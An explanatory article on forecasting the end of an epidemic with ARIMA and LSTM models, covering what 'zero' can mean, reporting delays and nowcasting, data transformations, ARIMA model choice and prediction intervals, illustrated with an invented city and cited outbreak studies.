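# Forecasting when an epidemic will reach zero with ARIMA and LSTM models

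## What a case count is and what "zero" can mean

Epidemic forecasting uses past counts of cases, hospital admissions or deaths to estimate future ones. A common way to estimate when a shrinking epidemic will end is to fit a statistical model to the daily or weekly counts, extend the fitted curve past the last data point, and find the date when it reaches zero. Statisticians call the extension an extrapolation and its length in days or weeks the horizon.

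ARIMA and LSTM models are especially common in this work. ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) is a linear formula that predicts the next count, or the next change in the count, from a few recent values and prediction errors. To forecast further ahead, it uses its own predictions as input. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a neural network that processes the series one step at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next, so it can fit nonlinear patterns that a linear formula misses. Both models are fitted only to the past of the series, and the LSTM is usually trained on many short stretches of it.

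Neither ARIMA nor LSTM models represent people, contacts or chains of infection. So what the forecast date means depends on what the counts measure and which event "zero" refers to.

### Incident counts and running totals

An incident count is the number of new cases (or deaths) in one day or week. A cumulative count is the running total since the epidemic began. An epidemic curve plots incident counts against time. In teaching materials from the CDC, the US public health agency, the curve shows when people fell ill, but many published curves use the date of the report, which is later.

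When an epidemic ends, the incident count goes to zero and the cumulative count flattens out at its final total. The two are easy to confuse. *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections* (Mwenebitu, Areda and colleagues, 2026) follows the official reports on the 2026 outbreak of Bundibugyo virus disease, a form of Ebola, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. From 14 May to 14 July, confirmed cases rose from 8 to 2,073, while the daily growth rate of that total fell from 0.463 to 0.024 and its doubling time lengthened from 1.5 days to almost 29. The same reports show the total growing by about 30 cases a day in mid-June and about 47 a day in the week before 14 July, so the outbreak was adding cases faster than a month earlier even though a chart of the total would seem to be levelling off. The growth rate fell because it is measured against the total,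 which had become so large. These daily figures are rough, since officials revised the totals as they cleaned their records. Mwenebitu and colleagues warn that slower proportional growth does not prove the outbreak is under control.

Surveillance also misses people. Boudreau and St-Onge (2026), in *Probability generating functions for epidemiological time series*, distinguish the number of people infected at one moment, the number newly infected over a period, and the number of cases a health system records. In their example model of California, the health system records 20% of newly infectious people and reports weekly. If five people became infectious in a week, the report would show zero cases about one time in three.

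### The reproduction number and the halving time

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one case infects. Counts fall when it stays below 1. Estimating R directly takes detailed knowledge of how the disease passes between people, so epidemiologists often calculate it from the growth rate r, which they can read from the counts. *Inferring generation-interval distributions from contact-tracing data* explains that R and r are linked by the generation interval, which is the time between one person's infection and their infecting someone else. If every generation interval had the same length T, then R = e^(rT), the formula in *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* (2026). The doubling time is ln(2)/r. When r is negative, ln(2)/|r| gives the halving time, the number of days in which the incident count falls by half.

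Suppose a city reports 100 cases on its last day of data, and the count halves every 14 days. Its growth rate is −ln(2)/14, or −0.0495 a day, which is a fall of 4.95% a day compounded continuously, or about 4.8% from one day's count to the next. The halving time can be read from the series, but calculating R also requires outside knowledge about the disease, such as its generation interval. With a generation interval of 5 days, R would be about 0.78. *Real-time inference of the end of an outbreak* (Ogi-Gittins, Polonsky and colleagues, 2025) uses an average gap of 15.3 days between linked Ebola cases, which would give an R of about 0.47.

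### Why the curve never gets there

If the halving time holds, the city's expected count t days after the last data point is 100 × e^(−0.0495t) cases a day. "Expected" here means the average over many imagined runs of the same epidemic. The expected count falls to 1 a day after ln(100)/0.0495 ≈ 93 days, to 0.5 around day 107 and to 0.1 around day 140, but it never reaches zero.

| Days ahead | Expected cases that day | Chance of no case that day | Expected cases still to come |
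|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | practically none | 1,970 |
| 28 | 25 | practically none | 493 |
| 56 | 6.3 | 0.2% | 123 |
| 84 | 1.6 | 21% | 31 |
| 93 | 1.0 | 37% | 20 |
| 112 | 0.39 | 68% | 8 |
| 140 | 0.10 | 91% | 2 |

The third column assumes that cases arrive independently around the average (a Poisson distribution). This is only roughly true, because infections come in clusters. The last column adds up the expected cases on all later days. On day 93, when the curve crosses 1, the city should still expect about 20 more cases.

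When cases are missed, the true crossing comes later than the reported one. If the city records half of its cases, the true count today is 200, and it falls to 1 a day on day 107, one halving time after the reported count does. The reported curve has the same slope whether or not cases are missed, so the undercount can't be detected from it.

### Chance and whole numbers

Real epidemics end because infected people come in whole numbers. If the last three cases happen to infect nobody, no fraction of a case remains to spread the infection. More generally, Jacob (2010) states in *Branching Processes* that when a model counts individuals and the number of people each one infects is random, extinction occurs at a random but finite time.

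Aliee, Rock and Keeling (2020) worked out how such a model relates to the smooth curve in *Estimating the distribution of time to extinction of infectious diseases*. Their simplest case has n infected people who infect nobody and each recover at rate d. On average, the first recovery takes 1/(dn), the next 1/(d(n−1)), and the last 1/d, so the average time to extinction is (1/d)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n). This grows only with the logarithm of n, so starting with ten times as many infected people adds just 2.3/d. The smooth curve for the same epidemic is at about 0.56 of a person at that time, almost regardless of n.

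When infection continues, the level rises to roughly 0.56/(1 − R). With R at 0.8 it is 2.8, so the average extinction date comes while the smooth curve still shows nearly three infected people. For sleeping sickness in two Congolese health zones, Aliee and colleagues got levels of 1.50 and 2.26. These figures count people infected at one moment, so they don't transfer to the city's count of new cases a day, but they show that "below 1" is a convention. Aliee and colleagues report that earlier studies of sleeping sickness set the threshold anywhere from 1 new infection per 10,000 people to 1 per 1,000,000. A curve that halves every 14 days takes 93 days longer to reach a threshold 100 times lower.

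Some modellers treat a fraction of an infected person as a probability. *Epidemic Extinction in a Continuous SIRS Model with Vaccination* (2026) treats a modelled low point of 0.3 infected people as a 30% chance that the infection persists and a 70% chance that it has died out. It assigns no chance of extinction to a low point of one person or more. This underestimates the chance of extinction when the low point is close to one, because if the true number followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, nobody would be infected 37% of the time.

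Chance can end an epidemic even when R is above 1, if few people are infected. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* (2020) treats each remaining case as the start of its own chain of infections. If one chain dies out with probability q, then n chains all die out with probability q^n. If q is one half, five chains all die out about 3% of the time. Social distancing makes this more likely, but a steady arrival of infected travellers (five a day in the example) largely undoes its effect.

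### Five events that people call zero

The earliest and most visible zero is the first day with no reported cases. It can come well before day 93 in the invented city, because a place that averages two cases a day reports none on about one day in seven. A health department might want this date to schedule contact tracers or laboratory staff. It is weak evidence that the epidemic is over, since there may be three cases the next day, and a laboratory that closes on Sundays can produce a zero by itself.

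An expected count below one is a property of the fitted curve, and nobody can observe it. It is useful for planning and comparison. A control programme choosing between two screening strategies needs to know roughly how long each would have to run and what it would cost, and a common threshold gives both the same endpoint.

Zero can also mean that the last chain of transmission has ended, which is what most people mean by the end of an epidemic. *An exact method for quantifying the reliability of end-of-epidemic declarations* defines an epidemic as over when no further local cases will ever occur. Nobody can know this at the time, so the method uses the counts so far to estimate its probability and finds the first date on which that probability reaches, say, 95%. Whoever decides when to send an emergency team home needs this date. Ogi-Gittins and colleagues studied such a team in the 2018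 Ebola outbreak in Équateur Province in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which had 54 recorded cases. The risk of further cases after the team left would have fallen below 5% by 23 July if surveillance had caught every case. The team would have had to stay until 27 August if surveillance had caught only half, because a missed case can continue a chain of transmission after the last recorded one. How much risk is acceptable is for policymakers to decide. *Exact calculation of end-of-outbreak probabilities using contact tracing data* explains that a lower probability threshold allows an earlier declaration but makes it more likely that the declaration will have to be reversed.

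An outbreak officially ends when it is declared over under a fixed rule. For Ebola, the World Health Organization (WHO) waits 42 days, twice the longest incubation period. The declaration lets governments relax isolation, contact tracing and other measures. Uganda's Ebola outbreak officially ended on 27 August 2026 after 20 confirmed cases, 15 of them imported from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to Xinhua's *WHO, Africa CDC declare end of Ebola outbreak in Uganda* (2026). The outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was still going on, and the health agencies said neighbouring countries remained at risk of imported cases.

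Lasting elimination is a different kind of zero because it allows cases. O'Reilly (2026) describes successful elimination as a drop from stable, widespread circulation to sporadic, localised outbreaks. For measles in the Americas, a country loses the status when one lineage of the virus has circulated continuously for 12 months or more. Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026) reported that the three countries lost it on that criterion in November 2026. The region as a whole eliminated measles in 2016, regained the status in 2024 after a lapse, and lost it again in November 2025 because of transmission in Canada. Vaccination programmes and their funders need to know about this kind of zero to decide how much protection to keep paying for. It depends on immunity and imported cases, and a falling curve of daily counts doesn't show either.

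### Forecasts and projections

The predicted date of any of these events also depends on what the model assumes about the future. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024) distinguish forecasts from scenario projections in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*. A forecast is an unconditional prediction of what will happen, so its stated range has to include uncertainty about future behaviour, policy and new variants. A scenario projection describes what would happen if certain conditions held, usually without giving the probability of those conditions. An official planning next week's hospital beds wants a forecast, while one choosing between two vaccination policies wants projections that differ only in the policy.

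*Redefining pandemic preparedness* summarises a talk on British government advice in which Marc Baguelin of Imperial College London makes a slightly different distinction. He uses "projection" for an extrapolation that holds present conditions constant, and "scenario" for one that assumes they change. In these terms the city's 93 days are a projection, because the expected count falls below 1 after that time if the halving time stays at 14 days for three months.

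The assumption behind a long-range projection can matter more than the data. Mwenebitu and colleagues extended the cumulative case count from the same Congolese reports to 14 January 2027 in three ways. A logistic curve, which levels off symmetrically, gave about 2,435 cases. A Gompertz curve, which levels off more slowly, gave about 3,508, and a constant 47.6 new cases a day gave about 10,839. They labelled all three as conditional scenarios. *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty*, an evaluation of a large American COVID-19 modelling project, puts the practical limit of epidemic forecasting at a few weeks and recommends explicitly stated scenarios for anything longer, which includes most projections of when an epidemic will end.

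ARIMA and LSTM forecasts depend on past patterns continuing, a condition that is easy to overlook because nobody has to write it down. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted ensemble learning outperforms statistical, machine-learning, and deep-learning models for varicella forecasting*, fitted both kinds of model, among others, to eleven years of monthly chickenpox counts from the Chinese city of Nanjing. They used only past counts, the calendar and a marker for the pandemic years. They left out weather and vaccine coverage because the 2026 and 2027 values were unknown when the models ran, and forecasting those values first had widened the prediction intervals in pilot runs. They therefore call their figures for 2026 and 2027 a projection, conditional on past patterns continuing.

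## Preparing a short and noisy series

Before fitting an ARIMA or LSTM model, a forecaster must choose which date to assign each case, whether to count cases by day or week, whether to model new cases or the running total, and whether to transform the numbers. These choices can shift the forecast date of zero cases by weeks, and the choice of date can even make cases appear to fall when they aren't falling.

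### Date of onset or date of report

Each case has separate dates for infection, first symptoms, testing and reporting to the health authority. The date of infection is usually unknown, so forecasters choose between a date soon after it (first symptoms or the test) and the date of report. *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance* (Mellor, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off. Counts by date of report are complete as soon as they appear, but they show the epidemic late. Counts by date of test follow the epidemic more closely, but those for the most recent days are too low because some cases have not yet been reported, a problem called right truncation.

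The delay depends on the disease and the reporting system. *Nowcast-It* (Tariq, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives delays of several days for influenza and Ebola, months for tuberculosis and years for AIDS. *Nowcasting officially reported highly pathogenic avian influenza outbreak counts* (Xiang and Zhu, 2026) found that at the end of a week, official international records held only 7.6% of the bird flu outbreaks eventually listed for that week.

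If reporting delays stay the same, dating cases by when they were reported does little harm to a forecast of when cases will reach zero, because a steady decline keeps its halving time and only shows up later. When delays change, the measured halving time partly reflects changes in how fast the laboratory works, because clearing a backlog adds old cases to today's count and falling behind lowers it.

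### How missing reports look like a decline

Suppose the invented city's cases are steady at 100 a day instead of falling, and the health department dates them by onset. It learns of 20% of each day's cases on the same day, 50% by the next day, 75% after two days, 90% after three and all after four.

| Days ago | True cases | Share reported so far | Count in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 100% | 100 |
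| 3 | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| 2 | 100 | 75% | 75 |
| 1 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 0 | 100 | 20% | 20 |

A straight line fitted to the five counts falls by 20 cases a day, from 27 today to zero in 1.35 days. An exponential curve fitted to the logarithms of the same counts halves every 1.8 days and drops below one case a day in about nine days. The straight line accounts for 96% of the variation in the counts, so the quality of its fit doesn't reveal how much the forecast depends on the choice of curve.

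Real data behave in the same way. Mellor, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *An application of nowcasting methods* that about 20% of each week's norovirus cases in England in the winter of 2023/2024 were reported after the week had ended. Without a correction, recent cases seemed to tail off.

Revisions can also lower earlier figures. According to *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), real-time estimates of COVID-19 hospital admissions were mostly higher than the end-of-season estimates, probably because officials had revised the data so heavily. A forecaster therefore needs to know how a source's data have been revised in the past, and can't assume that its latest figures are too low.

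### Dropping recent days or estimating them

The simplest remedy is to leave out the days that are still incomplete. In the example, these are the last four, and without them a longer series would correctly show a steady 100. The forecast then starts four days earlier, however. England's official norovirus reports leave out the latest week because its data are still incomplete.

The alternative is nowcasting, which means estimating the cases that have happened but haven't yet reached the data. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that insurers use to estimate claims not yet filed. The method starts with a table that has one row for each day of onset and one column for each length of delay. Recent rows have gaps at the longer delays, but older rows show what share of cases usually arrives with each delay.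 If 4 cases have arrived so far and 40% have usually arrived by this point, the estimated total is 4/0.40 = 10 cases. If 10% usually arrive with a delay of three days, one of those ten should do so.

To get a range, Johnson and colleagues repeat the calculation for past dates and compare each estimate with the count eventually reported. For German COVID-19 hospital admissions in 2021 and 2022, the resulting 95% intervals contained that count 96% of the time.

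In the invented city, dividing each count by its reported share gives 100 on all five days, and the decline disappears. But today's estimate is much less certain than the others. A count of 20 varies by about 4.5 either way by chance, and dividing by 0.2 turns this into about 22 cases. The estimate also depends on the reporting shares staying the same. If a public holiday cuts the same-day share to 10%, the count will be 10, the estimate will be 50, and a false decline will reappear.

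In England in the week ending 14 January 2024, initial norovirus reports were unusually low, and both models that used partial data gave estimates that were too low. A model that ignored the latest seven days and forecast them from earlier ones wasn't affected. Over the whole winter, though, the models that used partial data did better. Mellor and colleagues scored the daily estimates with a measure that penalises both misses and needlessly wide ranges, so lower is better. The two partial-data models scored 2.29 and 3.03, the model that forecast the latest week scored 4.57, and repeating the previous week's counts scored 7.73.

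Short outbreaks make nowcasting harder. By default, the method of Johnson and colleagues uses a history three times as long as the longest delay, so a 40-day delay calls for 120 days of data. A forecaster can instead use delays estimated from another place or group, but in the German data this made the scores 14% worse overall. For children under five, whose reports arrived faster than average, the error more than doubled. Delays also change during an outbreak, as Tariq and colleagues found in the 2018 Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where reporting patterns shifted as the conflict escalated. Their toolbox therefore estimates delays only from recent weeks and lets the user choose how many.

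Near the end of an epidemic, today's count is often zero, and dividing it by the share of cases expected to have been reported, such as 0.2, still gives zero. But if three people fell ill today and each has a 20% chance of having been reported, there is a 51% chance that none of them has been. Johnson and colleagues include an adjustment for days with no reports so far. A forecaster working by hand should leave those days out.

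A forecaster who feeds nowcasts into an ARIMA or LSTM model should include the uncertainty in those nowcasts, for example by fitting the model to many sampled versions of the recent counts. Otherwise the model will treat the estimates as complete data. Saving a dated copy of each release also helps, because later tests can then use only the figures available at the time. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026) describes cases in which unreliable real-time data made the CDC's combined forecast less accurate, while a Google model run afterwards could use the corrected figures.

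### Weekdays, batches and changes in testing

Daily counts usually have a weekly cycle. Gallagher, Creswell and colleagues (2025), in *Identification and attribution of weekly periodic biases in global epidemiological time series*, compared COVID-19 data from 200 countries and found that most reported too few deaths at weekends. In Israel the dip came on Friday and Saturday, the weekend there. Some countries, such as Sudan, caught up mostly on Monday, while others, such as Japan, caught up over the whole working week. British deaths had a strong weekly cycle when counted by date of report but none when counted by the date on the death certificate, so the cycle there came from how deaths were reported. Gallagher and colleagues didn't have death-certificate dates for other countries, and they point out that case counts may also depend on when people choose to get tested.

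Batch reporting is an extreme form of the same problem. According to *A Multi-Period Curve Fitting Model for Short-Term Prediction of the COVID-19 Spread*, Riverside County in California reported no COVID-19 data on weekends, so its series had two zeros every week. If the series ends on a Sunday, these zeros may cause a model to forecast the end of the epidemic too early.

The weekly cycle can also change. *Critical Periods, Critical Time Points and Day-of-the-Week Effects in COVID-19 Surveillance Data* found that in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, tests were 2 to 2.3 times as likely to be reported on a weekday as on a Sunday. The gap was larger under strict public health measures than under looser ones, so a weekday correction estimated in one phase may not suit the next.

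Changes in testing are harder to remove because they leave no regular pattern. An undercount alters the halving time only when the share of cases detected changes. If the city's true cases were steady and the share it detected fell from 40% to 20% in 14 days, the reported count would halve, just as it would in a real decline. Plotting the number of tests next to the number of cases can expose this, if the city publishes both. The undercount can be large. ECDC's *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026), from the European Union's disease agency, cites an estimate of 2,321 to 8,011 infections in the Congolese Bundibugyo outbreak by 13 June, when laboratories had confirmed 782.

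### Weekly totals and moving averages

Weekly totals remove the weekday cycle and most batch effects. Tariq and colleagues describe them as a compromise between fine detail and irregular reporting. However, they leave fewer data points. Seventy days become ten weeks, and a model with several parameters can't learn much from ten numbers. The last week also has to be complete. A forecaster who has only weekly data shouldn't interpolate daily values, because these would not be real observations.

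The date when a forecast falls below a threshold depends on whether cases are counted by day or by week. The invented city's expected daily count falls below 1 on day 93, but its expected weekly total doesn't fall below 1 until about day 135.

A moving average replaces each daily count with the average of several days, so the series still has one value per day. Suppose counts vary independently around 100 with a standard deviation of 10. A seven-day average reduces the standard deviation to 10/√7, or about 3.8. Consecutive averages share six of their seven days, so the change from one to the next is the newest count minus the one that dropped out, divided by seven. The standard deviation of that change is about 2, compared with about 14 for the daily change in the raw counts.

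A seven-day average makes the series look very easy to forecast, because six of the seven days in tomorrow's average are already known. Prediction intervals for tomorrow's count will be several times too narrow if they are based on the model's small errors on the smoothed series. The smoothed series also reaches zero late, since the average stays above zero until there have been seven days in a row without cases.

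An average of the latest seven days lags behind the epidemic by about three days. On the city's last day it would be 117, although the count is 100. A centred average removes the lag by using the three days on either side, as the neural-network study *Integrating gated recurrent unit in graph neural network* did, but it can't be calculated for the latest three days. If a forecaster smooths a whole series this way and then tests a model on its last part, the training data will contain information from the test period. *Forecast evaluation for data scientists* calls this data leakage and explains that it is easier to cause in forecasting than in other machine learning. *Assessing the Utility of Over‐The‐Counter Medication to Track Influenza Season Timing*, a study of influenza in South Africa, used a centred average only to study the timing of seasons and used the original weekly counts for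 forecasting.

### New cases or the running total

Running totals form a smooth curve that almost any flexible model can follow, and they make percentage errors look small. A miss of 20 cases is 20% of a daily count of 100 but only 0.2% of a running total of 10,000.

The errors are also no longer independent, although standard fitting methods assume they are. An extra 30 cases recorded by mistake on one day stay in every later total until someone corrects them. If the daily errors are independent and equally large, the errors in the totals on days 50 and 60 have a correlation of √(50/60), or about 0.91. The fitting method treats these totals as separate evidence even though they share most of their error.

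King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, measured the effect of fitting a model to running totals instead of weekly new cases. They simulated 500 outbreaks of 39 weeks at each of three noise levels and fitted a smooth transmission model to each outbreak both ways. With running totals, the 99% confidence intervals contained the true reproduction number, which they had set in the simulations, only about 25% of the time. These fits looked excellent but greatly underestimated the noise.

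The estimates were about right on average because, as King and colleagues explain, the running total and the count of new cases grow exponentially at the same rate early in an outbreak. This does not apply in a decline, when the running total flattens towards a final size that the model also has to estimate. They advise against ever fitting a model to cumulative data.

The problem goes away if the model first takes the daily changes in the total, because these are the new cases. But they also expose corrections to earlier counts. Santa Barbara County in California reported a total of 2,742 cases on 26 June 2020 and 2,712 the next day, which gives −30 new cases. *A Multi-Period Curve Fitting Model for Short-Term Prediction of the COVID-19 Spread* applies such corrections to earlier days. Gallagher and colleagues left out negative counts.

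### Raw counts, square roots and logarithms

Large counts vary more than small ones, so a model fitted to raw counts fits the peak more closely than the tail, even though the tail matters most for forecasting zero. Transforming the counts can even out this variation. The best transformation depends on how the noise grows with the average count. The square root works if the variance equals the average, as in a Poisson distribution, and the logarithm works if the standard deviation is a fixed percentage of the average.

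*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) examined how errors in European COVID-19 forecasts grew with the predicted level. They grew almost in proportion to it, so the logarithm evened them out better than the square root, though not perfectly. Single-digit counts may behave more like a Poisson distribution, in which case the logarithm exaggerates their noise. On the log scale, a Poisson count with a mean of 100 has a standard deviation of about 0.1, compared with roughly 0.5 for a mean of 4.

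The logarithm also turns an exponential decline into a straight line, which suits ARIMA models. LSTM users usually rescale the series to between 0 and 1 as well. Because the logarithm of zero doesn't exist, forecasters commonly use log(1 + x). Bosse and colleagues give a rule of thumb that the added 1 makes little difference when the count is above 5. The city's expected count falls to 5 after about 60 days, and from then on the added 1 flattens the line. log(1 + x) falls at half the rate of log(x) when the count is 1, and at an eleventh of the rate when it is 0.1.

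A model that extends a straight line in log(1 + x) misses this bend, and the date it predicts for zero cases is an artifact of the constant added to x. With the city's current slope, the line reaches log(1 + x) = 0, or zero cases, on day 94. If the forecaster adds 0.1 instead of 1, the date moves to day 140. In both cases, the forecast is negative after that date.

Converting back to the original scale causes another error, because the average of the logarithms isn't the logarithm of the average. Ecologists have argued over this for years, and *revisiting advice on the analysis of count data* traces a widely cited criticism of transformed counts largely to confusing the two. If one day has no cases and another has 8, the average is 4, but averaging log(1 + x) and converting back gives 2. A forecast made on the log scale and converted back without correction will tend to fall below the average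 count and make an epidemic seem closer to its end than it is.

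## Fitting an ARIMA model and extending it to zero

An ARIMA model fitted to the invented city's raw counts can forecast zero cases in about 20 days, but when fitted to the logarithms of those counts, it forecasts that cases will take 93 days to fall below one a day. The difference comes from a few settings that the forecaster or the software fixes before forecasting, and a short epidemic series gives little evidence about which settings are right.

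### The equation

An ARIMA model has three whole-number settings, p, d and q. The setting d is the number of times the forecaster differences the series, which means replacing it with its day-to-day changes. The city's last three expected counts are 110.41, 105.08 and 100. Differencing once gives −5.33 and −5.08, and differencing again gives about a quarter of a case.

If w(t) stands for the differenced value on day t, the model is

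w(t) = c + φ1·w(t−1) + … + φp·w(t−p) + ε(t) + θ1·ε(t−1) + … + θq·ε(t−q)

The innovation ε(t) is the part of day t's value that the rest of the formula does not predict. The φ coefficients weight the last p values, the θ coefficients weight the last q innovations, and c is an optional constant. When d = 0, w is the series itself.

The software searches for the values of c, φ and θ that make the observed series most probable, treating the innovations as independent draws from one normal distribution. To forecast, it sets every future innovation to zero, the mean of that distribution, then calculates each future w in turn and sums the predicted changes to get counts.

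Some simple forecasting models are special cases of ARIMA. ARIMA(0,1,0) without a constant is a random walk, in which tomorrow's count is today's plus an unpredictable step. Adding a constant makes it a random walk with drift, which moves up or down by the same average amount every day.

### What 45 days of data can settle

*ARIMA modelling in Python* sets out the usual procedure, taken from a textbook by Hyndman and Athanasopoulos. The forecaster plots the data, transforms them if the noise grows with the count, and differences them until they are stationary, meaning that their average, variance and day-to-day correlations stay constant over time. Autocorrelation plots then suggest values for p and q. The forecaster uses a numerical criterion to choose among nearby models, then checks the residuals (the model's errors on the data used to fit it) for patterns the model missed. A well-documented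 Italian forecast from April 2020 used 45 daily counts, which are enough to carry out every step but not to get a firm answer from each.

A unit-root test helps the forecaster choose d. A series has a unit root if shocks to it never fade, so that 30 extra cases today raise the forecast for every later day by the same amount. Differencing removes a unit root. The standard test, the augmented Dickey-Fuller (ADF) test, measures whether the series tends to return to its average or trend. Its starting assumption is that the series has a unit root, and it rejects this only on strong evidence.

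If shocks fade by 10% a day, half of a shock is gone after about a week and the daily carry-over is 0.9. Estimated from 45 days of data, that carry-over would have a standard error of roughly √((1 − 0.9²)/45), or 0.065. It would therefore be about 1.5 standard errors below 1, while the version of the test that allows for a trend needs about 3.5 to reject a random walk. Small-sample bias narrows the gap a little, but the test would still miss most series of this kind, so a failure to reject is very weak evidence that shocks persist. The test also compares a random walk only with fluctuations around a straight line, and an epidemic that rises for five weeks and falls for one looks like neither.

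Autocorrelation plots have a similar problem. The autocorrelation function (ACF) is the correlation between the series and itself shifted by one day, two days and so on. The partial autocorrelation function (PACF) is what remains of each correlation after allowing for the shorter shifts. In textbook cases, an ACF that drops to zero after shift q suggests a model with q past innovations, and a PACF that drops to zero after shift p suggests one with p past values. But about 95% of the correlations in pure noise fall within ±1.96/√n, which is ±0.29 for 45 points, so only strong correlations can be distinguished from noise. Even for pure noise, a plot of 20 shifts will show about one correlation outside that range.

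For this reason most forecasters make the final choice of p and q with the Akaike information criterion, AIC = 2k − 2 ln L, where L is the probability of the data under the fitted model and k is the number of quantities estimated from the data. They choose the model with the lowest AIC. Adding coefficients raises L, so the 2k term penalizes each one.

How clearly AIC favors one model depends on the length of the series. In *Comparison of ARIMA and LSTM for prediction of hemorrhagic fever*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2022) fitted seasonal ARIMA models to Chinese case counts from 2013 to 2018. For the 72 monthly counts, the three best models had AICs of 763.74, 764.51 and 764.62. The difference of 0.77 between the first two means that the runner-up has about 68% as much support as the best model, so they are nearly tied. For the roughly 2,200 daily counts, the best model's AIC was 40 points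 lower than the runner-up's, which is a clear difference. Zhang and colleagues also repeat a rule of thumb that ARIMA needs at least 50 past observations.

On short series, AIC tends to favour models with too many coefficients. The corrected version, AICc, adds 2k(k+1)/(n−k−1) to AIC. Differencing 45 counts twice leaves n = 43 values. The correction is then 3.2 for a model with six coefficients and an estimated noise variance (k = 7), and 0.3 for a model with one coefficient (k = 2). The difference of 2.9 is larger than the gap between Zhang and colleagues' three best monthly models, so with 45 counts the correction alone can change which model is selected.

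AIC can't be used to choose d, because differencing changes the data used to compute the likelihood L, and AICs computed from different data aren't comparable. This matters for forecasting when an epidemic will reach zero because d affects the forecast's path more than p or q does.

The last step is to test whether the residuals look like pure noise. The Ljung-Box test adds up their squared autocorrelations over, say, ten shifts. With 43 residuals, an autocorrelation of 0.2 at one shift adds about 1.8 to the total, and a model with six coefficients fails only when the total exceeds 9.5, so the test will usually miss a modest leftover pattern. The test also checks only the fit to past data, and a model whose residuals are pure noise can still give absurd forecasts.

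### Where the forecast goes after the last data point

The long-range path of an ARIMA forecast depends mainly on d and on whether the model has a constant. *Non-seasonal ARIMA models*, from an online copy of the same textbook, and R-bloggers' *Constants and ARIMA models in R* list the possible combinations. The table applies them to the city, assuming the forecaster has data for its last 45 days and cases halved every 14 days throughout.

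| Setting | Long-range forecast | Result for the city |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0, constant | Returns to the average of the data | Climbs from 100 towards about 360 a day |
| d = 0, no constant | Shrinks towards zero | Can follow the halving curve |
| d = 1, no constant | Levels off | Stays at 100 if p = q = 0 |
| d = 1, constant | Straight line | Zero in about 20 days at today's slope |
| d = 2, no constant | Straight line | Zero in about 20 days |
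| d = 2, constant | Parabola | Falls to about 88 on day 5, then climbs |
| d = 1, constant, on logarithms | Fixed percentage fall each day | Below 1 a day after 93 days |

A model with d = 0 and a constant forecasts a return to the average of the 45 days. The high counts early in that period, which began at 883 cases, raise the average, so the forecast rises again. With d = 1 and no constant, the forecast may keep falling for a while if the model has a φ term, but each day's fall is a fraction of the one before. If φ1 is 0.9, the city's forecast levels off at about 54 cases a day and stays there.

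The settings that produce a date are those whose forecast is a straight line. At the end of the data, the city's count is 100 and falling by 4.95 a day, which would bring it to zero in about 20 days. With d = 2, the line continues the decline in the last few observations. ARIMA(0,2,0) repeats the last daily change, −5.08, and crosses zero just before day 20. With d = 1 and a constant, the slope is the average change over the whole series, so the date depends on the length of the series. Over the last 14 days, the count fell from 200 to 100, or 7.1 a day, which would bring it to zero in 14 days. Over all 45 days, it fell by an average of 17.8 a day, which would bring it to zero in less than six. If the data also included the rise of the epidemic, the average change could be positive and the line would go up.

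None of these lines stops at zero, and by day 30 the ARIMA(0,2,0) forecast is about −52 cases a day. Forecasters usually cut off the negative part of the chart, which makes the epidemic appear to end, although nothing in the model represents an ending.

The straight line also implies that transmission keeps falling. A loss of five cases a day is a fall of 5% when there are 100 cases, 10% when there are 50 and 20% when there are 25. With a generation interval of 5 days and the formula R = e^(rT), R would have to drop from 0.78 today to 0.61 on day 10 and 0.37 on day 15. So the forecast of zero in 20 days assumes that control of the epidemic will improve at an increasing rate, although the line appears only to continue the current trend.

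On the log scale, d = 1 with a constant gives the same percentage fall every day, which is how cases decline when R stays constant. On day 20, when the raw-scale line reaches zero, the log-scale forecast for the city is 37 cases a day, with more than 700 cases still to come. Constant R is also an assumption, and it can fail if people relax their precautions as cases fall. But unlike a constant loss of five cases a day, it is a claim about the epidemic that an epidemiologist can challenge.

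One other model in the table has forecasts that never go negative. It has d = 0, no constant and φ1 = 0.952, so each forecast is 95.2% of the one before, which reproduces the 14-day halving on raw counts. This model is not the usual choice because software normally includes a constant when d = 0.

### How wide the intervals are

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the future count with a stated probability. Its width for an ARIMA model depends on the size of the innovations and how long each one affects the forecast.

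In ARIMA(0,1,0), an innovation shifts every later count by its own size. If the innovations have a standard deviation of 10 cases, about the Poisson noise in a count of 100, their sum after 20 days has a standard deviation of 10 × √20 ≈ 44.7. With the drift set at today's slope, the forecast for day 20 is 0, with a 95% interval of ±1.96 × 44.7, or about ±88 cases.

In ARIMA(0,2,0), an innovation changes the slope, so ten extra cases tomorrow become 20 extra the day after and 200 by day 20. The variance after h days is 10² × (1² + 2² + … + h²). For h = 20, the sum of squares is 2,870, the standard deviation is about 536, and the interval is about ±1,050, which is too wide to be useful for a city with 100 cases a day. Yet the central line, which most readers look at, reaches zero on about the same day in both models.

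A θ coefficient narrows the interval because it lets the model treat part of each forecast error as temporary, such as an error caused by a late batch of reports. In ARIMA(0,2,1) with θ1 = −0.8, the interval on day 20 is about ±270. But 43 values determine θ1 only to within about ±0.18. The interval would be about ±105 at −0.98 and about ±450 at −0.62. The software's interval ignores this uncertainty in θ1.

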